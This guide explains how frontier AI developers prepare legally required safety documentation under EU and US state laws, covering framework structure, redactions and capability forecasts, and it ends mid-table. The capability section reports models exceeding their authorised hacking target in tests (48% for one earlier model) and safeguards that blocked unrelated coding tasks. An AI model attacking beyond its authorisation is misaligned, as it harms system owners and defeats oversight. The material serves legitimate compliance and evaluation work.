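# Safety documentation for frontier AI models: what goes in it, how to evidence and update it, and which parts cost most

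## What safety documentation is, who must write it and who reads it

Safety documentation for a frontier AI model is the written record of what the model can do, what serious harm it could cause, what its maker has done to prevent that harm, and how the maker checked. "Frontier" loosely means the most capable general-purpose models of the day, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Legislators define the word more narrowly, based mostly on how much computing power went into training. The developer (EU law says "provider") is the company that trains the model and is responsible for it. The safety file is all the safety documents the developer keeps on a model, both public and confidential.

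For years, developers wrote these documents voluntarily. The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 now require them, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 will from January 2027.

### The documents and their readers

Most of the file depends on the framework, the company-wide document in which a developer explains how it assesses and limits severe risks across its models. It covers which capabilities would be dangerous, how the developer tests for them and what safeguards follow. California and New York require large developers to publish their frameworks, so anyone may read them. California's SB 53, whose text appears in AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), an entry in a public archive of AI laws, also requires large developers to comply with their frameworks, so a careless promise can become a violation. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for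 laboratory staff, stresses that these commitments are legally binding.

In Europe, developers also send the framework to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The *Overview of the Code of Practice* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) describes this copy as complete and unredacted. The AI Office is also the main reader of the Model Report, in which a developer applies its framework to one model, or a group of related models, and explains why the remaining risk is acceptable. The developer submits the report before release, and the public may get a summary.

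The public normally reads the system card, which a developer releases with a model to describe its abilities, tests and safeguards. Customers use it to decide whether a model suits their purpose, and researchers and journalists use it to check the company's claims. SB 53 requires developers to publish a transparency report whenever they deploy a new or substantially modified frontier model, and a system card that contains the required information counts as one. New York has the same rule.

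Here, a developer "deploys" a model when it makes the model available to a third party, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate it. A company could therefore use a powerful model internally for months without having to publish a transparency report. The internal-use summary partly fills that gap. In it, a large developer summarizes for the state any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from using its models internally. In California, the developer sends the summary to the Office of Emergency Services every three months by default, or on another reasonable schedule it specifies in writing. In New York, the summary goes to a new office within the Department of Financial Services, and that office must agree to any other schedule.

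An incident report describes what went wrong, when, and whether internal use was involved. These reports go to the same two state offices and, in Europe, to the AI Office. Both states exempt incident reports and internal-use summaries from their public records laws, so outsiders will mostly learn about incidents from anonymised annual reports. California's office must produce these from 2027 and New York's from 2028.

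The technical records support all these documents. They describe how the developer trained the model, on what data, with how much computing power and energy, and what the tests produced. Someone else can use them to reconstruct a claim made in the higher-level documents. The EU's Code of Practice includes a standard form for the basic facts about a model. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, the form is for the AI Office, on request, and for the "downstream" companies that build products on the model. The developer keeps the form for at least ten years.

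The public and confidential versions of a document can differ considerably. California and New York let a developer black out passages to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other law. The developer must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the full text for five years. Reviewers of a published document should look for those explanations, because without them they cannot tell whether a result was withheld or the test was never run.

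### From model cards to legal duties

This form of documentation goes back to 2019, when Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and colleagues, most of them at Google, proposed the "model card", a short document to accompany a trained model. It would give the model's intended uses and its measured performance, broken down by groups of people and conditions of use. They were worried about models that worked well on average but badly for some of the people they affected, not about catastrophic risks.

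As general-purpose language models spread, developers began to publish longer system cards, which also covered the filters and usage rules around a model. OpenAI's March 2023 card for GPT-4 described what outside testers had managed to make the model do and what the company changed before release. Developers then began to publish frameworks in addition to these descriptions of existing models. A framework commits a company in advance to what it will do if a future model turns out to be dangerous. Anthropic published its framework in September 2023, OpenAI in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024. That same month, sixteen companies promised at a summit in Seoul to publish their own.

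These voluntary documents shaped the law directly. In SB 53's findings, California's legislature credits the major developers with making frameworks an industry best practice, but adds that "not all developers are providing reporting that is consistent and sufficient". New York's legislature adopted nearly the same sentence. Neither legislature names a company or gives a count, so the finding is better evidence of why legislators acted than of how poor the voluntary reporting was. A developer that already publishes a framework and system cards will find much of what the statutes require familiar.

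### Which models and companies the laws cover

Legislators have used the amount of arithmetic done in training a model as a stand-in for its capability. They measure it in operations, each roughly one addition or multiplication. The threshold is 10^25 operations in the EU and ten times higher, 10^26, in California and New York.

The two thresholds also work differently. EU law refers to general-purpose AI models "with systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models, rather than to "frontier" models. According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, a model falls into this category if it has "high impact capabilities", which it is presumed to have if its training used more than 10^25 operations. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if it judges the capabilities or impact equivalent, and it can amend the threshold as technology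 changes. Kodama and Chen note that the AI Office may waive the requirements for a company above the threshold.

California has no such flexibility. It defines a frontier model as a foundation model (a general-purpose model trained on broad data) that took more than 10^26 operations to train, so a model that took fewer doesn't qualify, however capable it is. The count includes later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes. Suppose a developer spends 8 × 10^25 operations on a base model and another 3 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning. The total is 1.1 × 10^26, which makes it a frontier model in California, although neither stage alone would have done so. In the EU, the base model alone would have been enough to trigger the presumption.

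Computing power is a crude measure, but a developer can estimate it before training starts, and nobody can reliably estimate capability that early. A company becomes a "frontier developer", and its duties can begin, once it has started training a model on which it intends to use that much computing power. SB 53 also requires California's Department of Technology to review the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and to consider whether companies can tell in advance that they are covered and whether outsiders can verify it. The department can only recommend changes.

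A second threshold, based on revenue, determines which frontier developers count as large. A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year, so a small laboratory owned by a high-revenue company counts as large. Frontier developers below the threshold must still file a basic transparency report and incident reports, and they must not mislead anyone about catastrophic risk. Only large developers must produce the framework, the risk-assessment summaries and the internal-use summaries. Article 51 contains no revenue test, so a start-up with hardly any income can fall into the EU's top category because of one model.

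### The four regimes

| Regime | Whom it binds | When it applies | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with the Code of Practice | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk on the EU market | Duties since 2 August 2025; enforcement since 2 August 2026 | European Commission, through the AI Office |
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers, with further duties for large ones | Since 1 January 2026 | State attorney general |
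| New York RAISE Act | The same classes, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | From 1 January 2027 | State attorney general, alongside the new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers, with further duties for large ones | From 1 January 2027; audits from 1 January 2028 | State attorney general |

In the EU, a model's compliance deadline depends on its release date. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, a model placed on the market after 2 August 2025 had to comply from the start, while an older one has until 2 August 2027. The first enforcement powers, which took effect a year after the first duties, now apply. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models* that these powers cover any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it has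 its headquarters. They include demanding information, testing a model and, in the most serious cases, taking it off the market. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the European Commission says it prefers to start with technical discussions with developers and may use its formal powers if those are not enough.

The Code of Practice is voluntary and subordinate to the Act. Independent experts drafted it, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025 in three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The Model Report comes from the Safety and Security chapter, the only one specific to models with systemic risk. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter.

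A developer that does not sign the Code, as Meta has not, must still meet all the Act's requirements and show compliance by what the Act calls "alternative adequate means". Kodama and Chen quote the Commission's guidelines, which give the example of a gap analysis comparing the developer's own measures with those in the Code. According to the same guidelines, non-signatories should expect more requests for information and for access to their models, since the AI Office will know less about how they work. Refusing to sign may well increase the amount a developer has to write.

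Signing the Code makes supervision more predictable, because the European Commission (2025) has said that it will focus on whether signatories adhere to it. But signing does not by itself prove compliance. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act this summer, notes in its preamble that codes of practice "do not grant a presumption of conformity". A signatory can rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance, but its file still has to show that the company followed the Code.

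The American state laws are very similar. The final text of New York's law, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repeats California's definitions of frontier model, large developer and catastrophic risk almost word for word, which the original bill did not. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a law-firm alert, says the governor signed the final version on 27 March 2026 and that it is closer to California's law than the earlier text was. Commentary from 2025 may therefore describe provisions that no longer exist.

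Illinois came third, when its governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes the law as largely modelled on the other two, with the major addition that large developers must have an independent third party audit them every year. The safety file therefore has a new reader, an auditor who compares what the company wrote with what it did. *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*, a local news article from before the signing, reports that the bill gives the state attorney general sole authority to seek penalties.

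Law firms disagree about when the Illinois duty to have a framework begins. DLA Piper (2026) lists only the audit provisions as starting on 1 January 2028, while Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says the framework duty starts then too. The difference should matter little to a large developer that already has to publish a framework in California.

Two developments in 2025 and 2026 could have changed these dates but apparently did not. In Europe, the summer's amending regulation postponed the rules for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those in certain regulated products, to December 2027 and August 2028. Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* (2026) confirms that it does not suspend or defer the duties for general-purpose models. In the United States, President Trump issued an executive order aimed at limiting state regulation of AI shortly before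 New York's governor first signed the RAISE Act (Morrison Foerster, *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*). Illinois then legislated despite what *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) calls strong opposition from the administration. In late July 2026, DLA Piper still gave 1 January 2027 as the effective date in both states.

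## Building the outline: one set of headings for several legal duties

The EU and the three states require much of the same information, but in different documents and under different names. A developer that writes each document from scratch will do the same work several times and will probably contradict itself somewhere. It is easier to keep one set of headings, store each fact under one of them and draw every filing from there. Nine headings are enough:

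1. Model and versions: what the model is, how the developer trained it, which versions exist and how they differ.
2. Capabilities and limits: what the model can do, what it does badly, and what its successors will probably be able to do.
3. Risk assessment: which severe harms the model could contribute to, how likely they are, and why the developer decided to go ahead.
4. Test results: every test that bears on those risks, with enough of the method for someone else to interpret the score.
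5. Safety mitigations and monitoring: the measures that limit what the model does or what users can do with it, their weaknesses, and how the developer watches for trouble after release.
6. Security: whom the developer is protecting the model from, and how.
7. External reviews and compliance records: reports by outside testers and auditors, and who inside the company approved what.
8. Incidents: what went wrong, when, and what the developer did about it.
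9. Updates: version numbers, dates and the reason for each change.

No law prescribes this order. The risk assessment comes before the test results so that readers know which harms worry the developer when they judge whether it ran the right tests, but the reverse order would also be reasonable.

The same headings work for the framework and for the documents on a single model. For example, heading 7 of the framework might contain a promise that outside testers will examine any model that reaches a certain risk tier (a defined level of capability or risk at which stated safeguards become necessary). Under heading 7 of the Model Report, the developer should then name the testers for that model or explain why it did not reach the tier. An auditor will compare the two passages, so the author should compare them before release, when a broken promise is still easy to fix.

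### Which heading covers which duty

The EU duties come mainly from the Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. Measures 7.1 to 7.7 cover the Model Report, and Measure 10.1 covers records a developer keeps in case the AI Office wants them. The Model Documentation Form, the standard form for basic facts, is in the Code's Transparency chapter. xAI did not sign that chapter, so it need not use the form, but the AI Act still requires it to document the same kinds of facts.

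Most of California's duties are in section 22757.12 of SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). Subsection (a) lists what the framework must contain, (b) covers its revision, (c) the transparency report and (d) the internal-use summary. In the New York State Senate's text of the RAISE Act, section 1421 contains the transparency requirements and section 1422 the reporting duties. Illinois requires the same types of document, according to the bill summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315*.

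| Heading | Code of Practice, Measures | Model Documentation Form | SB 53, section 22757.12 | RAISE and SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Model and versions | 7.1; 10.1 (architecture, integration into other systems) | Nearly all of it: names, dates, architecture, size, licences, intended uses, training, data, computing power, energy | (c)(1) | Transparency report |
| 2. Capabilities and limits | 7.1(1); 7.3(4); 7.5 | – | (a)(2), for dangerous capabilities only | Framework |
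| 3. Risk assessment | 7.2; 7.3(1)(a)–(d) and (h) | – | (a)(2), (a)(4), (a)(10), (c)(2)(A), (d) | Framework; transparency report; internal-use summary |
| 4. Test results | 7.3(1)(e)–(g); 10.1 | – | (c)(2)(B) | Transparency report |
| 5. Safety mitigations and monitoring | 7.3(2); 10.1 | – | (a)(3) | Framework |
| 6. Security | 7.3(3) | – | (a)(7) | Framework |
| 7. External reviews and compliance records | 7.4; 10.1 (processes and key decisions) | – | (a)(1), (a)(5), (a)(9), (c)(2)(C)–(D) | Framework; transparency report; annual audit in Illinois |
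| 8. Incidents | 7.6(4); reports under Commitment 9 | – | (a)(8); reports under section 22757.13 | Incident reports |
| 9. Updates | 7.6; 7.7 | A new version when the facts change | (a)(6), (b) | Framework, with a yearly review |

The three state laws are similar enough that one text can usually satisfy all of them. However, Kodama and Chen of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, note that New York requires more detailed frameworks than California does. A developer covered by both laws should therefore write its framework to New York's standard and publish that version everywhere.

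Changes to the wider risk landscape and internal use each belong under more than one heading. Measure 7.5 requires a developer to tell the AI Office about anything in the model that materially changes the wider risk landscape. A far more efficient architecture would count, and belongs under capabilities. A chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before answering) that has become harder for people to read would also count, but it belongs under heading 5 because it affects monitoring. The requirements on internal use are even more scattered. The Code requires a description of how the developer uses the model to build, oversee or test other models. SB 53 requires a passage in the framework on the risks of internal use and a regular summary for the state. The simplest solution is to write one full account under heading 3 and refer to it from the others.

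### Duties found in only one regime

The EU imposes the most duties that have no counterpart elsewhere. In the Model Report, a developer must detail its safety margins, the allowance it makes for error when it judges a risk acceptable. It must also state the foreseeable conditions under which its justification would no longer hold, and describe its plans for developing the model over the next six months. It must supply the principles the model is meant to follow, including the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a user types anything. For each relevant test, it must attach at least five random samples of inputs and outputs. In the framework, it must estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of its models has reached. Section 22757.12 contains none of these duties, so a developer that starts from its California documents will find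 the largest gaps under headings 2, 3 and 4.

The lists of risks differ too. Kodama and Chen point out that the Code lists harmful manipulation and SB 53 does not. SB 53 includes a model that commits murder, assault, extortion or theft without meaningful human oversight, which is not a separate item in the Code. A shared risk assessment must cover both lists, and the developer should mark which entries go to which authority.

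California requires a few simple facts that a Model Report can omit, including a way for the public to contact the developer. New York's section 1428 requires an additional disclosure from large developers, and MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) reports that the state will charge these companies to fund its oversight. California's SB 53 has no equivalent of either. But MultiState also notes that New York dropped the whistleblower protections and third-party audit that were in earlier drafts.

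The annual audit is the main duty that only Illinois imposes, though Davis Wright Tremaine also counts stronger internal whistleblower procedures among the state's additions. A developer could leave the audit part of heading 7 empty until 2028, but auditors will need records, and staff cannot easily recreate the reasons for a decision a year later.

Illinois also requires developers to send documents to different offices. Internal-use summaries go to its emergency management agency, according to the Illinois Senate GOP's *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026), while incident reports go to both the agency and the attorney general within 72 hours. A list of recipients at the front of the file helps, since the same text may go to more than one office.

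### One file or several

The strongest reason to keep a single master file is consistency. SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were made in good faith and were reasonable at the time. If a system card and the Model Report give different scores for the same test, somebody will ask which is wrong, and the developer will have to show that the mistake was innocent. A master file also saves work. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* recommends that companies check how far they can reuse the governance and documentation they already have.

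There are also good reasons to keep separate files. An employee who corrects the list of supported languages does not need to see the known weaknesses of the safeguards against biological weapons, and a single file containing everything would be valuable to a thief. An error in a master file also spreads to every filing. Under the Code, a developer may leave its records of processes and decisions where they are and compile them when the AI Office asks.

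A master index is probably the best compromise. For each fact, it lists the source, the date, the person responsible, who may see the fact and which filings include it. Sensitive material stays in separate, restricted stores, and each authority still gets its own document. When a score changes, the index shows every filing that needs correcting.

The next choice is between one report per model and one for a group. The Code allows a joint Model Report only if nobody could understand the risk assessment and mitigations for one model without reference to the others. For example, a joint report makes sense if a developer trains a small model on the answers of its own larger model and relies on tests of the larger one to argue that the smaller one is safe. Two models that only share a brand name do not qualify. Variants of a model, such as those with different tools or safeguards, do not each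 need a report because the Code treats them as the same model. The developer must still describe how their risks differ.

With a joint report, a material change to one model means reopening the document for all of them, and readers have to keep checking which model a paragraph is about. Where the Code allows either format, separate reports with a shared annex on common methods will usually be easier to maintain.

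Some reports cover all the models a company has on a given date. Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report, the subject of METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), covered the models the company had on 15 July. This format suits risks that come from the company's whole operation rather than any single model, such as AI speeding up AI development. Such a report does not replace the Model Report, which is due before each model goes on the market.

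Reusing the system card as California's transparency report is the easiest choice to defend, since SB 53 expressly allows it and almost every large developer writes a card anyway. The card must contain seven items: the developer's website, a means of contact, the release date, the languages, the types of output, the intended uses and any general restrictions on use. Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps they took under the framework. Research staff writing a long account of test results can easily forget basic items such as the contact address. Putting all the required items on one page at the front, with references to the fuller passages, helps prevent such omissions and also helps the regulator.

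In the EU, the card can supply much of the Model Report's public summary, but it cannot replace the report itself, because few developers would want to publish everything the report must contain. A developer may refer the AI Office to information it has already provided, so if it sends the Office the card, the Model Report can cite the card for what it covers and add the remaining, confidential information.

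METR offers a template for the framework. A developer writing its first framework is less likely to omit a required topic if it starts from a template, and outsiders can compare frameworks more easily when they share a structure. However, the developer risks copying the template's commitments along with its headings. Kodama and Chen point out that a company that breaks its own framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation in California, so someone with authority over the relevant work should approve each borrowed commitment. A template also doesn't help with the model-specific parts of the file, where most of the evidence has to go.

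### Public and confidential versions

The EU and California protect secrets in nearly opposite ways. In the EU, the regulator sees almost everything, though the public may see little. A signatory must give the AI Office access to the Model Report by the time the model goes on the market, and may redact only what national security laws require. It cannot withhold trade secrets from the Office, which must keep them confidential under Article 78 of the AI Act. The framework must reach the Office within five business days of its approval.

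A developer that cannot finish the Model Report in time may deliver it up to 15 business days late if the AI Office considers the developer to be acting in good faith. The developer must still provide an interim report immediately, with its reasons for proceeding and any material changes to the risk landscape. In a rushed release, the author therefore needs to finish heading 3 first. The detailed test results can come slightly later, although an honest justification probably can't be written without them.

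The public receives less, because a signatory must publish summaries of its framework and Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". It may remove anything that would weaken its safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. It does not have to publish a summary for a model that meets the Code's criteria for being at least as safe as a suitable reference model.

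California's SB 53 makes publication the default, and a developer may redact only when necessary on one of the statute's grounds, such as protecting trade secrets or public safety. Avoiding embarrassment is not one of those grounds, and neither is protecting commercially sensitive information that is not a trade secret. The developer must explain each redaction and keep the full text for five years. The law does not require it to send that text to the state, so officials may never read the redacted passages unless a dispute arises.

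The wording of the explanation therefore matters. A reader learns almost nothing from "Removed for security reasons", whereas "We removed the questions in a test of chemical weapons knowledge because they would help an attacker" confirms that the test exists and shows what kind of detail is missing. The author should write the explanation while making the redaction and record the legal ground, who approved the redaction, where the full text is and when the five years end.

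Redactions can also make a document misleading even when every remaining sentence is true, for example if a developer publishes four reassuring results and blacks out a fifth, alarming one. Before publication, someone who has read the full text should check that the public version leads to the same conclusion as the full one.

### The evidence Anthropic withheld in November 2026

Outside evaluators often see more than the public does, and their agreement with the developer may limit what they can publish. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it cannot publish all the information relevant to its safety work, because some of it could help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Its solution is to give evaluators deep access and have them publish "evidence and reasoned conclusions". In October 2026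 it announced that a team from METR had begun to receive access similar to an employee's.

The limits of that solution became clear three weeks later, when METR published its study of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the redacted material. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and warned that some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what had been redacted.

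Anthropic told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a commercial reason but also partly a safety one, since anyone worried about the pace of AI development has grounds not to publish methods that would let other companies go faster.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It estimated, with substantial uncertainty, that most of the speed-up came from using AI in the research. METR also said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. This ambiguity makes the redactions a bigger problem, because other experts might have reached a different estimate if they could have seen the evidence.

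Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, asked Anthropic for the unredacted report. Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland refused on 4 December, citing the same commercial sensitivity (White, 2026, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*). White said Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions and accepted that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work", a trade-off the company was still assessing.

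Byrne (2026) replied the same day in a letter also headed *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*. He accepted that there was a case for not publishing the material, but argued that it could still be shown to a parliamentary committee in confidence, and asked for a copy by 11 December. Byrne's argument is stronger, because rival developers would learn nothing from a confidential copy unless it leaked. Anthropic's stated reason therefore justifies withholding the evidence from the public much better than withholding it from the committee. The risk of a leak is real, but White did not mention it in the letter.

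The researcher Ajeya Cotra had made a broader case for openness in September. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that safety standards cannot develop if everyone has to rely on opaque judgment. The science of how people might lose control of AI is young and has no settled methods of measurement, and companies do not yet make standardised claims that an auditor could simply verify. On this view, confidential review by a trusted evaluator is a poor substitute for publication, because evaluators are still working out what good evidence looks like and need other researchers to correct them. The argument is persuasive for methods and reasoning but weaker for details that would directly help an attacker or speed up a competitor. A developer can often publish its methods and reasoning without those details.

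Neither SB 53 nor the Code would have required Anthropic to publish the missing evidence. SB 53's redaction rule applies to documents that a developer publishes to comply with the statute, but this report was METR's own. Under the Code, the AI Office might see some of the same material, because a Model Report must cover the use of a model to develop other models and any new techniques that materially change the risk landscape. The Office could not share that material with the public.

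Developers can still adopt METR's practice of stating how much the redactions matter. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that, except where noted, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions. The November notice stated the opposite. SB 53 does not require such a statement, but one sentence at the front of a public document, signed by someone who has read the full version, would tell readers how far they can rely on the rest.

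## Describing the model: known capabilities, projected capabilities and limitations

A Model Report starts by describing the model, because a test score means little unless the reader knows exactly which model it belongs to. Measure 7.1 of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models, Safety and Security Chapter* requires a high-level account of the model and how the developer built it, its actual and expected uses, every version on the market or in use, and a specification of how the developer intends it to behave. Developers have years of practice with most of this, but less with forecasting what their next models will be able to do, which the Code also requires.

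### The model, its uses and its versions

The documentation describes the model's architecture, training method and training data, and how these differ from those of the developer's other models on the market. A useful description of a difference states what changed and how that affects older evidence. For example, if a developer takes an existing base model and adds a month of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on security tasks, the developer should say that its earlier tests of hacking ability no longer apply but its earlier description of the base model's training data still does.

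The Code calls for some of these facts at three levels of detail. The Model Documentation Form in the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models, Transparency Chapter* recommends only 20 words on architecture, 400 on the training process and 200 on the reasons for the main training choices. The Model Report needs a fuller account, and the records kept under Measure 10.1 need a detailed description of the architecture. Under the form, the AI Office can ask for the number of parameters (the values a model learns in training) to two significant figures, while companies building on the model get only a range, such as 500 billion to 1 trillion. It is safest to write the detailed version first and cut it down.

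The form covers the uses the developer intends, but Measure 7.1 also covers how people have used the model so far. Before release this mostly means internal use, and "Our engineers use it for coding" is not detailed enough. The AI Office needs to know, for example, whether the model can change training code without human review, or whether it grades its successor's safety tests.

The list of versions is easy to get wrong because a developer can release one model under two names. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations must apply for access to Mythos. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (2026), the blogger paddo points out that the previous Fable, 5.1, scored 5.1 points below Mythos 5.1 on the coding benchmark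 Terminal-Bench because its cyber safeguards interfered with tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. Some requests that trigger the safeguards go to a weaker fallback model, and paddo notes that every successful attack in Anthropic's own tests ran on that model. The description should therefore cover the fallback model too, even though no customer chooses it.

The Code's definition of a model includes versions with few or no safeguards, so a developer that keeps a version without refusal training for its own tests must list it. Each entry also needs an identifier and a date, because outside testers often see an early copy. METR (2026), summarizing its pre-release evaluation of Mythos 5.2, dates its observations to 23 September, almost seven weeks before release, and adds that its later study calls the copy it tested "Model 3 Early". Without such a label, a reader would assume METR had tested the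 final product.

The specification of intended behaviour has four parts: the principles the model should follow, how it should rank them when they conflict, the topics on which it should refuse instructions, and the system prompt. For example, if a business tells a model to discuss only cooking and a user describes a medical emergency, the specification should make clear which takes priority. A developer may use different system prompts in its app, coding tool and service for businesses, so it should supply each prompt with its date and the product that uses it.

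### Capability, propensity and affordance

Under Measure 7.1, developers should also describe the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances. A capability is something a model can do, a propensity is something it tends to do, and an affordance is something its situation makes possible, such as access to tools, passwords or computing power. Developers often fail to distinguish the three, although each needs different evidence and a different remedy.

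GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, illustrates all three. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports a score of 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity benchmark. This score is evidence of capability, but it doesn't show whether Astra would attack a system without permission. To test that propensity, OpenAI gave models a difficult or impossible task and checked whether they went beyond their authorised target. Its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without production safeguards, and Astra did so in 0% of cases. Astra's affordances are whatever it can reach in a given product. Even a model with both the skill and the tendency to attack could do little damage in a sealed test environment, whereas a rare lapse could be serious if the model had an open internet connection and an administrator's password.

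The 0% figure needs two more details. The first is whether Astra also ran without production safeguards, which OpenAI's comparison leaves unclear. If it ran with them, part of the improvement may come from the safeguards rather than the model's own tendencies. The second is the number of trials. After *n* independent trials without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* (at 95% confidence), which is 3% after 100 trials and 0.3% after 1,000.

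Affordances can also change a capability score. Digital Matters' *GPT-6 Astra Scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that Astra achieved that score with OpenAI's own harness, the software that presents tasks to a model and manages its tools. It scored 62.7% with the standard harness that the benchmark's organisers use for every company. A model description should give both figures, since a customer with a simpler setup may get a result closer to the lower one.

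The Code's appendix lists 14 capabilities, 10 propensities and 13 affordances and other sources of risk, which make a convenient checklist. The last list includes items that many authors would not expect, such as the number of users, weak infrastructure security and how easily someone could remove the model's safeguards.

Capability statements are most useful when they refer to a defined level, so that readers learn who the model could help, with what, and where that help stops. In its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic judges that the model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon. It also judges, "with some uncertainty", that the model cannot replace the rare experts whom a novel weapon would require.

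A single overall score is much less informative. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, breaks down the research institute Epoch AI's combined index. Astra leads Fable 5.1 overall, by 166 to 164, but trails it in software engineering, by 164 to 167. High scores also may not carry over to a job. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on Epoch's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, including the two at the top of its index.

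### What the developer must predict

The Code calls for predictions in three places. Under Measure 1.1, the developer's framework must include an estimate of when the developer will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier its models have reached so far, with a separate estimate for each systemic risk that has tiers. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and it can draw on forecasts made jointly with other companies, but the developer must give its assumptions and uncertainties. Because a model counts even if it is unreleased, the estimate should start from the developer's best internal model, which may be well ahead of anything on sale.

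Measure 7.3 covers the next six months. In the Model Report, the developer describes the techniques and resources (including other AI systems) it plans to use to improve the model, how future models may differ in capabilities and propensities, and what new safeguards it intends to add. Measure 7.5 covers technical advances with consequences beyond one model. Its examples include a new scaling law (a regular relationship between performance and inputs such as computing power) that points to a new way of improving models, and a technique that makes it easier to train one model across several sites. A regulator would want to know about such a training technique because it might allow companies without a giant data centre to build a frontier model.

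The Code's preamble treats information about future developments as subject to change, so a developer has little excuse for keeping its projections vague in case they turn out to be wrong.

Anthropic's September card, for example, said that the model's ability to speed up the company's AI research was "in line with current trends", but a model can be on trend while the trend gets steeper. Two months later, METR estimated that the pace had roughly doubled. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives METR's range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times. A useful forecast would have stated the rate, the period it was measured over and the level Anthropic expected six months later.

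Such forecasts can be enough to meet a threshold in a developer's framework. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that Anthropic's framework has a threshold for AI-driven acceleration. The company meets it if it observes *or expects* progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much. In an amended securities filing on 10 November, Anthropic said it had met the threshold because of what it expected from future models.

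### A six-month forecast, step by step

METR's time horizon is a convenient worked example. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the task length, measured in human working time, at which a model should succeed 50% of the time. METR times skilled people on each task, runs the model on the same tasks and fits a curve relating its success rate to the human time. The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long a model can work alone, since AI agents usually finish several times faster than people. The human testers are also new to each project, so a 27-hour task is closer to 27 hours of work for a new freelancer than for an experienced employee.

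*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November update, puts the time horizon of the best public models at 27 hours, doubling about every 3.6 months. The projected horizon is the current horizon multiplied by 2 raised to the number of doublings. At that rate, six months contain 6 ÷ 3.6 = 1.67 doublings, so the horizon after six months would be 27 × 2^1.67, or about 86 hours.

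Measure 1.1 calls for a date, which means doing the same calculation in reverse. If a developer has set a tier at 80 hours, or two working weeks, the waiting time is the doubling time multiplied by log₂(80 ÷ 27), or about 1.57.

| Doubling time | Horizon in six months | Same, if today's figure is off by a factor of 2.3 | Time until 80 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
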